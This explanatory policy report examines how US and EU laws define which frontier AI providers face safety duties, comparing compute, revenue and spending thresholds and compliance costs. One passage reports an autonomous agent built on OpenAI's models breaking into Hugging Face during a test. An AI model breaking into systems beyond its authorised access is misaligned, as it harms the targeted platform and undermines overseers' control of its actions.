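# Which AI Providers Must Follow Safety Rules: Setting the Definition by Regulation and Revising It Each Year

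## What does it mean to define covered AI systems by rule?

A law that puts safety duties on AI companies has to identify the companies and systems it applies to. Most recent laws and bills of this kind in the United States and Europe target the small group of companies that develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A company that has these duties is a covered provider, and a model or system whose development or release triggers them is a covered system. The legislature can define both terms in the law itself, or it can set the duties and let a regulator define the terms by rule, meaning a regulation with the force of law. In one version of the second approach, the regulator revises the definitions every year, weighing what the duties cost small firms, what models can do in fields that matter to national security, and whether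 developers release their models openly.

### Statute or rule

When Congress or a state legislature writes a definition into a statute, only another statute can change it. An agency can change a definition it wrote itself, but in the United States it must normally go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which means publishing a proposal, taking public comments and answering them before the new rule takes effect.

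*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains the trade-offs between setting a definition by regulation and by statute. Agencies can issue more detailed rules than Congress can, amend them sooner, and build up specialist knowledge that congressional offices lack. A statute takes far more political effort, but it has more democratic legitimacy and stands up better in court, since some arguments that defeat a regulation have no force against an act of Congress. An agency also needs a statute to authorise its rule, and its definition can clarify the one in the statute but generally cannot override it.

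Many schemes mix the two. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later rescinded, broadly described the models it covered, including, for example, those that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also directed the Commerce Department to write precise technical conditions and update them regularly. Until the department did so, a numerical threshold applied, based on the amount of computation used in training. Deciding whether a model met the description took judgement, but a developer could check the threshold with arithmetic.

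The main argument for delegating the definition is speed, because AI can advance faster than Congress legislates. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI law. They then split it into separate bills to suit the committees, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". In April, the developer Anthropic had given a restricted release to Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software flaws across major operating systems on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that after this release the White House, which had set out to remove AI regulation, briefly considered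 government review of the most capable models before release, then settled for a voluntary scheme in June. Opposing a proposed three-year bar on state AI laws, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Weights, compute, models and companies

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new material. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through a service such as a chatbot. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer has not published its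 code and data.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers have favoured it as a test because developers can measure it and can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply. However, compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

A definition can be based on features of the model, the company or both, and the choice changes who has to comply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Obernolte and Trahan on 23 July, uses both. Training compute determines whether a model counts as a frontier model, and the developer's revenue and AI spending determine how much the developer has to do. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers, each of which includes the duties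 of the tiers below it.

| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | What puts a developer in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute line | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also passes set levels of revenue and AI spending | A published safety framework; a yearly independent audit; registration; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
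| Very large frontier developer | Passes much higher levels of both | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

A start-up with almost no revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold would therefore owe only the first row of duties. A retailer with very high revenue would owe none if it trains only modest models for its own warehouses. The bill counts a developer together with its affiliates, which makes it harder for a company to stay below the financial thresholds by splitting itself up.

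Laws also differ in whether they cover anyone besides the developer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put obligations only on model developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have put obligations on auditors and on firms that rent out computing power.

### What a covered provider has to do

CSIS compared nine schemes for governing frontier AI: six state bills, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, a document describing the severe harms their models might cause and how they plan to prevent them. They are also expected to publish it, at least in redacted form, assess each model's dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks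 they find. Nearly all the schemes also include security measures to keep outsiders from stealing or tampering with the models' weights.

The schemes differ beyond that core. Many require incident reports. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours, while SB 53 and the EU code vary the deadline with the severity of the event. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation. California and New York considered the same requirement but dropped it, so developers there need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Government testing before release remains voluntary in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, conducts these tests under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

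The FRONTIER Act would have stronger enforcement than the state laws. A developer that broke its reporting or audit rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. For a company near the threshold, being covered could mean having to hire an auditor or risking an order to stop work.

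### Covering too much and covering too little

A definition can cover providers whose models threaten nobody, and it can miss a provider whose model is dangerous. Lawyers call the first kind of definition overinclusive and the second underinclusive. The drafters of the FRONTIER Act wrote both errors into the bill as a standard. The Commerce official who adjusts the lines must try to take in the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and to leave out the rest. (The bill lets that official raise the lines but not lower them, so the official could release harmless firms and could not reach down for a dangerous one.)

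A definition written to avoid covering too many models over time tends to cover too few, and the reverse is also true. California's SB 1047 took both positions in a single summer. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained above a compute threshold, *or* any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as such a model did in 2024. Better training methods let developers get the same performance from less computation, so the performance test would have caught smaller models as methods improved. After critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the performance test with a cost floor, so that a model had to pass the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train. The cost floor excluded no models at the time, but it meant that the definition would narrow over the years instead of widening.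 As computing got cheaper, more and more models would have fallen outside the law, even some trained well above the compute threshold.

A definition can also be underinclusive because of wording unrelated to size. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and it counts only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as worded may well not cover the incident that prompted it.

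Vague wording can leave a company unsure whether the law covers it. The company may then spend money on duties it does not owe, or fail to comply by accident and pay a penalty. This is a reason to define coverage with numbers rather than descriptions, even though numbers go out of date more easily.

### Three considerations that pull apart

Concern for small firms is a reason to set a higher threshold based on firm size. Writing a safety framework and hiring an auditor cost money regardless of a firm's revenue, so the same duty takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. Obernolte defends his bill partly on this ground, describing it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* as one that "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models".

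Protecting national security is a reason to cover dangerous models whatever their size. Every US bill in CSIS's comparison covers CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and a specialised model much smaller than a frontier model might help with one of these. Executive Order 14110 allowed for this by setting a compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes.

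Open release can be a reason for or against covering a model. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them or monitor their use, which is a reason to cover open models sooner. But the same loss of control makes some duties impossible to perform. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives, but a developer cannot shut down a copy running on someone else's computer. Small firms and academic researchers also build on open models, so a heavy duty on releasing weights would affect them indirectly, even if the law exempted them by name.

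Suppose a ten-person company trains a model on virus genomes and posts the weights online. A revenue test would exclude the company, but a test of biological capability may cover it. The regulator would also have to decide whether the open release is a further reason to cover the company or grounds for an exemption.

### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, and Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills at earlier stages. The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Its compute threshold is lower than the American ones, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

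No federal statute sets comparable duties. Existing national measures are voluntary, including an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) reported that several bills and drafts were circulating, but that there was no clear consensus on what a final law would contain or whether it should override state laws.

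The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte, one of its two sponsors, hoped for a hearing in November. The other sponsor, Trahan, has been reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July text would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, though she had not released the full text ten days later, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

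In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a different kind of bill. It would apply to the models with the most advanced capabilities and give their developers a "duty of care", an obligation to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block an unsafe release, subject to challenge in federal court. Under a version described in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled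 by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

Democrats won both chambers in that election and take control in January. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that Cruz said in November he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress. Trump, who has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, could veto a bill. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds they would need in each chamber to override a veto on their own.

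## What can a definition measure, and how soon does the measure go out of date?

Legislators who want to define covered providers by number have mostly used four measures: the computation used to train a model, the cost of that training, the developer's revenue, and the developer's spending on AI research. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act all use the same compute threshold. The three states apply a revenue test only to "large frontier developers", which owe the heavier duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) has a lower compute threshold and a test that a developer can meet through either revenue or research spending. The company has since turned that framework into a draft bill and pitched it to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches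 its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

In the table, 10^26 means a 1 followed by 26 zeros, so the American line is ten times the European one.

| Law or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 | For large frontier developers only: more than $500 million gross revenue in a year |
| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10^26 | The same |
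| SB 315 (Illinois) | More than 10^26 | A revenue test on the same pattern |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
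| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None |

The period a threshold covers matters as much as the amount. The FRONTIER Act totals spending and revenue over three years, so a developer reaches the $1 billion spending threshold at an average of about $333 million a year, a third of the yearly spending in Anthropic's test. The $50 million revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year. Most companies that can spend $1 billion on AI will have that much revenue, so the revenue condition mainly excludes laboratories from the higher tiers if they spend investors' money on a very large model and have not begun to sell anything.

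### Working out training compute

During training, a computer runs text through the model, measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and adjusts the weights. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it performs about two operations per weight to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. Engineers call the weights parameters, and the usual estimate is therefore:

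training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure that the research group Epoch AI also lists in its public database of AI models. This is above the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in Anthropic's proposal, but below the American threshold by a factor of about 2.6. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with a model of the same size.

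DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Only these active parameters belong in the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is about a third of the European line and a thirtieth of the American one, so DeepSeek-V3 crosses none of the compute lines in the table. DeepSeek nevertheless reported better scores for it than for Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks in its technical report. A regulator who used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25 and place the model well over the European line.

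A second way to estimate compute is to count chips and hours. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 40,000 chips would take about 13 weeks to perform 10^26 operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips do not run at full speed throughout.

### What compute tracks and who can check it

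Definitions use compute because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more computation to train it. Lower error tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler connect greater ability to greater harm because people can misuse a more capable model for worse things, and because more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that no research finding ties the 10^26 threshold to catastrophic risk. Supporters of California's SB 1047 chose it to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

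Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so a regulator can require notice or security measures while the model is still being developed. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without learning how the model works. If a developer owns its data centres, no cloud company can confirm the figure, so a regulator would have to inspect the developer's own records.

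Estimates of training compute made without access to the developer's records can be badly wrong. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have put the model on the wrong side of the European threshold. Epoch's range for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, covers nearly the whole gap between the European and American thresholds. A regulator cannot reliably apply a compute threshold from public information, so the threshold needs to come with a duty to report.

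A definition based on computation must also specify which computation to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first run on general text. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14%, and measuring it repeatedly would be a nuisance because many firms might fine-tune the same model. This was sensible advice for the models of the time. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering. OpenAI had trained it with much heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) after pre-training. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that such later stages took 10 to 20% of the total, and many observers expected that share to rise.

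The FRONTIER Act counts the original run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The preamble of the EU AI Act also mentions synthetic data generation, meaning the use of one model to write training text for another, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill does not. Ball and Ramakrishnan list further cases that a drafter would have to settle:

- A training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from a saved copy. The repeated work may or may not count.
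- A model keeps learning after release. If its everyday operation counts as training, almost any popular model will eventually pass the line.
- A covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the line. A drafter could treat the new model as covered by descent, or not.

They accept that a legislature could answer all of these questions. They worry that different legislatures would answer differently, so that two states with the same threshold would disagree about whether the same model is covered, and that developers near the threshold would arrange their training to suit the counting rules. A regulator with power to write detailed definitions could keep a single set of answers up to date, so these worries support defining coverage by rule more than they support abandoning compute as a measure. The regulator would still need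 staff who understood the training methods.

### Training cost

A cost test tracks compute closely, since chips and electricity make up most of the cost of a large training run. Developers can estimate that cost in advance from the planned compute and the price of renting chips. Under SB 1047, developers were to apply the $100 million cost floor using average market prices for cloud computing, so that a company with its own chips could produce a figure comparable with a renter's.

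Companies can stay under a cost threshold more easily than a threshold on any of the other three measures, sometimes without trying. According to Epoch AI, comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. A $100 million threshold would have excluded it, though it was among the leading models of early 2025 and Epoch's estimate puts it above the European compute threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model, and a company that wants to report a lower figure can move failed attempts, data and staff time into other budgets. None of the laws and proposals in the table uses the cost of a single training run.

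### Revenue and research spending

Revenue measures whether a company can afford compliance and, loosely, how many people use its products. It is a weak indicator of what the company's models can do. Its advantages are that auditors and tax authorities already check it and that a developer knows the figure before starting to train, because it covers a past period.

The state laws, like the FRONTIER Act, count affiliates' revenue, so a developer cannot avoid a revenue threshold by putting the model in a subsidiary with few sales. Deciding which revenue to count is harder. The state laws use gross revenue, so a large company with a small AI division easily exceeds the revenue threshold, and only the compute threshold keeps it outside the definition. Anthropic's proposal uses revenue from AI, which fits the purpose better but requires a rule for dividing mixed income. If a search engine puts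 an AI-written answer above its advertisements, accountants could defend a wide range of figures for the share of advertising revenue that came from AI.

Research spending is closer to what the drafters want to measure, because it shows how hard a company is trying to reach the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the last calendar year or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending means a well-funded start-up would come under the law before it had trained its first model. The FRONTIER Act uses only figures from the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month, so the same start-up would not reach the higher tiers until it had spent the money and made some sales.

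Private companies seldom publish this kind of spending, so the regulator would depend on what they report. The FRONTIER Act counts money whether the company books it as an expense or as an asset, so a developer can't buy $1 billion of chips and declare only a fifth of the price each year. The definition still covers only spending "attributable to" AI development, which is hard to determine for a data centre that may train models at night and serve customers by day. It also includes spending on security and evaluation, so safety work could push a developer just under the line over it. Few companies will be close enough for this to matter, but a drafter could remove the problem by leaving those items out.

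### Growing budgets push more models over the line

A compute threshold that covers only a few exceptional models one year can cover dozens a few years later. According to Epoch AI, only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020, while developers released more than 40 at that scale in 2023 alone. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, and other developers reach the same scale later.

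The same thing is now happening at 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models over that line at the end of 2024 and none known to be over 10^26. Epoch's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models over 10^25 and another 22 that Epoch thought were probably below it but could not rule out. Two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. If the largest runs have kept growing fourfold a year since Grok-3 came out in February 2025, they now use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, about 50 times the American line of 10^26.

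Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models fixed compute thresholds would capture by the end of 2028. Their 90% ranges are 103 to 306 models over 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and 45 to 148 over 10^26. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before. The count over the European threshold was 33 in mid-2025, so the forecast implies an average of 20 to 78 new models a year. The count had risen by about 13 in the preceding six months, although Epoch may have added some older models in that time. At that pace, the total would reach the lower end of the forecast.

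A separate forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), gives similar results for the American threshold. Its middle scenario has about 30 notable models over 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Steady growth between those dates would give roughly 120 at the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's range. But the uncertainty is large. Epoch's conservative scenario, in which investment levels off after the data centres now under construction, has 10 such models at the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. Its aggressive scenario has 80 and 528 on the same dates.

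These are counts of training runs, and a law may count something else. Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, but a statute that requires a report for each substantially modified model could require two reports. A count of models also exaggerates how many companies a threshold affects. Epoch's 33 models came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Growth in the number of developers with one or two models just over the threshold should worry a drafter more than growth in the number of models, since these firms are the least likely to have a compliance department.

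This is already a political issue in the EU. The French developer Mistral has two models on Epoch's list, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold is risky. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the European Commission had still not committed to changing it.

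### Better methods let strong models in under the line

Over the same years, the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. If that means developers need a quarter or a fifth as much compute each year as the year before, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 about a year and a half later. Even if no one tried to avoid the law, that model would be well below the American threshold and only just at the European one.

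Some techniques bring the figure down faster, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much compute each might save.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Together with related ways of reusing an existing model, this can save up to about 90% of the compute, so a student trained with 10^25 FLOP might match a model that would otherwise need 10^26. The teacher can belong to another company. In its framework, Anthropic asks for channels for developers to report unauthorised distillation of their models. A firm that copies a model this way may never run a large training job of its own.

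Model expansion means enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it instead of starting from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76% of training compute. In the best case, a developer could get the results of a 10^26-operation training run using about 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

A developer can use fine-tuning to get around a law that counts only the first training run. Suppose it stops pre-training at 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 1.5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. The total of 1.05 × 10^26 is over the American threshold, but the model would fall below it if only pre-training counted. Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it once it passed 15% of the original compute, about the level at which they found a measurable gain in general performance. The FRONTIER Act counts all fine-tuning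 compute.

The largest potential reduction in training computation comes from using more computation at run time. A reasoning model gives better answers when it uses more computation on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount at run time can make up for about 100 times less computation in training, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^26. The reduction may be even larger for mathematics and coding, but would require an enormous amount of run-time computation. No developer would offer this to millions of customers, because it would have to pay for the extra computation on every question, but a small group that wants to solve one difficult problem might be able to afford it.

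Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure savings of this kind, so the figures are rough. The general effect is still well established. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Epoch AI believes that o3-mini used less than 10^25 FLOP, which would put it below both the American and European compute thresholds.

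Heim and Koessler argued that a compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker and therefore safer model. That holds as long as the developer's methods stay the same. They acknowledged that methods improve, but expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Reasoning models arrived within months, and a good part of the progress then came from computation that the thresholds did not count. Compute still distinguishes a frontier developer's main model from a hobbyist's project, but it has become much worse at distinguishing a dangerous model from a harmless one when their compute differs by a factor of ten or so. Disputes over coverage will mostly be about models in that range.

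### Which way to move the number

A regulator reviewing a compute threshold may have good reasons to raise or lower it, according to Heim and Koessler. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a smaller training run can now produce the same ability. Evidence that models just over the threshold are harmless is a reason to raise it, as is the arrival of poorer developers, for whom the duties are a heavier burden. The number of people willing to misuse AI and society's readiness to withstand an attack also matter, and these can change even if the technology does not.

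The FRONTIER Act allows an official to raise the thresholds but not lower them. It also requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower them.

Kumar and Manning also examine a relative threshold, which captures every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far and rises automatically as that run grows. They expect it to capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a nearly constant workload, while the number above any fixed threshold grows. Epoch's middle scenario is broadly similar, with 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030.

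A relative line keeps the number of models a regulator has to deal with stable, but it can stop covering a model whose abilities have not changed, as Llama 3.1 405B illustrates. When Meta released it in July 2024, the largest run on Epoch's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25. A relative line would have stood at 5 × 10^24, far below Llama's 3.8 × 10^25. Seven months later, Grok-3 would have raised the line to 4.6 × 10^25. If the moving line applied to models already on the market, the law would have stopped covering Llama because a different company had trained a bigger model, even though anyone could still download Llama. Using a relative line therefore means assuming that risk exists mainly near the frontier. It also depends on a number that the leading developer may not publish, though a regulator could collect the figures in confidence and announce a fixed line each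 year.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think legislators have been measuring the wrong thing. They propose that a frontier AI law should apply to companies, selected by something like yearly research spending, and address everything risky they do.

Part of the argument for covering companies rather than models is that the definition would be more stable. Ball points out that developers change their models' weights almost weekly, and some researchers are working on models that learn continuously. A law that attaches duties to each new model has to define when a model is new, and that definition will be hard to keep current. It matters much less if the law covers companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has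 found, and report in between whenever it makes a decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially. These duties would apply whether the company called the result a new model or an update.

They also argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A company might fail to protect a training secret that would let a foreign government build powerful models, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models together, each below the compute threshold. It might have one model that is a capable autonomous agent with little knowledge of biology, and a weaker model with extensive knowledge of it. Testing each model separately would miss what the two could do together.

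Ball and Ramakrishnan take financial regulation as their precedent because they think AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers. Banks offer products that change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a sound product dangerous, so American law regulates many financial institutions as institutions. Drugs change slowly and rarely become riskier after they leave the factory, so the law approves them one at a time. The comparison with banks works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it is weaker for open weights, which leave the developer's control on release, much as a drug does.

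One objection is that a company could split itself up to stay under the spending line. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in bankruptcy, labour and banking cases. They add that an artificial split would be easy to spot because so few firms are at the frontier (five to ten in the United States, by their count). This seems right for American companies, but checking the research budget of a private developer in another country would be much harder, regardless of how the statute treats affiliates.

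Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that company-based coverage will miss dangerous models made by smaller firms. If methods improve enough, a developer far behind the frontier may be able to build a model that helps with a biological weapon. They answer that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need rules of their own. For the models left uncovered, they write that they have no "very good answer", and suggest spending heavily on society's defences. Their proposal therefore leaves out most strong models trained on small budgets, in exchange for better coverage of the companies where new dangers are likely to appear first.

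Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that a spending threshold would need changing much less often is also open to doubt. The list of leading developers may well change slowly, as they say, but the amounts that those developers and their followers spend are rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that investment in the largest training cluster has been growing about threefold a year. That is slower than the growth in compute, but fast enough that a $1 billion threshold would soon cover many more companies, so it needs regular revision too.

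Most of the American schemes in the table already combine the two approaches, applying a compute test and then a test of company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step. But the compute test still limits which of a covered company's models the law reaches. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to write a safety framework that applies to "each frontier model", which leaves out its smaller models. OpenAI would have to write a framework, but the framework would not have to cover a successor to o3-mini that stayed under the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would want the framework to cover the whole company.

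Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter, and other measures to determine what a developer must then do, because regulators need to decide early whom to examine and the better indicators of risk come late. Nobody knows how many users a model will have until after release, and capability tests need at least a partly trained model. Anthropic also starts from compute in its framework, but expects that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later as dangerous models get cheaper to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability threshold could discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities in their own models, since finding them would trigger the duties.

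*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after he vetoed SB 1047, describes thresholds as imperfect but often necessary. It advises policymakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating its value. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department adjust only the levels of the existing compute, revenue and spending thresholds. If training compute stopped being a useful guide, the department could raise the compute threshold but could not replace it with a different measure.

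## What do safety duties cost small firms, and do size exemptions work?

Lawmakers who exempt small firms from AI safety duties mostly worry about fixed costs, such as legal advice, a written safety framework and an audit. Other costs rise with the number of models, because the company must test and report on each one.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the Act then under negotiation. It puts technical documentation and a quality management system (a company's written procedures for checking its own work) at a flat €360,000. Testing a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would add about €464,000, covering five extra staff for three months and an outside evaluation.

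Suppose one company spends €20 million a year and releases one model, another spends €2 billion and releases ten, and both pay these rates.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | €20 million | €2 billion |
| Fixed cost | €360,000 (1.8% of budget) | €360,000 (0.018%) |
| Testing | €464,000 (2.3%) | €4.64 million (0.23%) |
| Total | €824,000 (4.1%) | €5 million (0.25%) |

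The large company pays six times as much as the small one, but a sixteenth as much as a share of its budget. Testing takes up ten times as large a share of the small company's budget, because the small company spends a tenth as much on each model. The fixed cost takes up a hundred times as large a share. A legislature that wants to spare small firms but still keep track of their models should therefore exempt them from the fixed costs first and keep the duties that apply to each model. California and New York do roughly this. In New York, every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents, while only large ones must maintain a safety framework, register with the state and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

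Small firms may also pay more for each hour of work. Economists estimating the cost of California's new privacy rules assumed that a company's own staff would spend 120 hours on a risk assessment, at an average of $56.40 an hour. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, objects that many small businesses would have to hire specialists. At the $148 an hour that cybersecurity consultants charge, the assessment would cost $17,760 instead of $6,768.

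### Estimates for frontier developers

The Future Society found that compliance would add 1.34% to the cost of developing a model at 10^24 FLOP, 0.42% at 10^25 and 0.07% at 10^26. The share falls because the developer's investment grows 33-fold from the smallest of these models to the largest, while the cost of compliance grows only 1.7-fold. The Future Society called the costs negligible and recommended stricter rules than the negotiators were considering.

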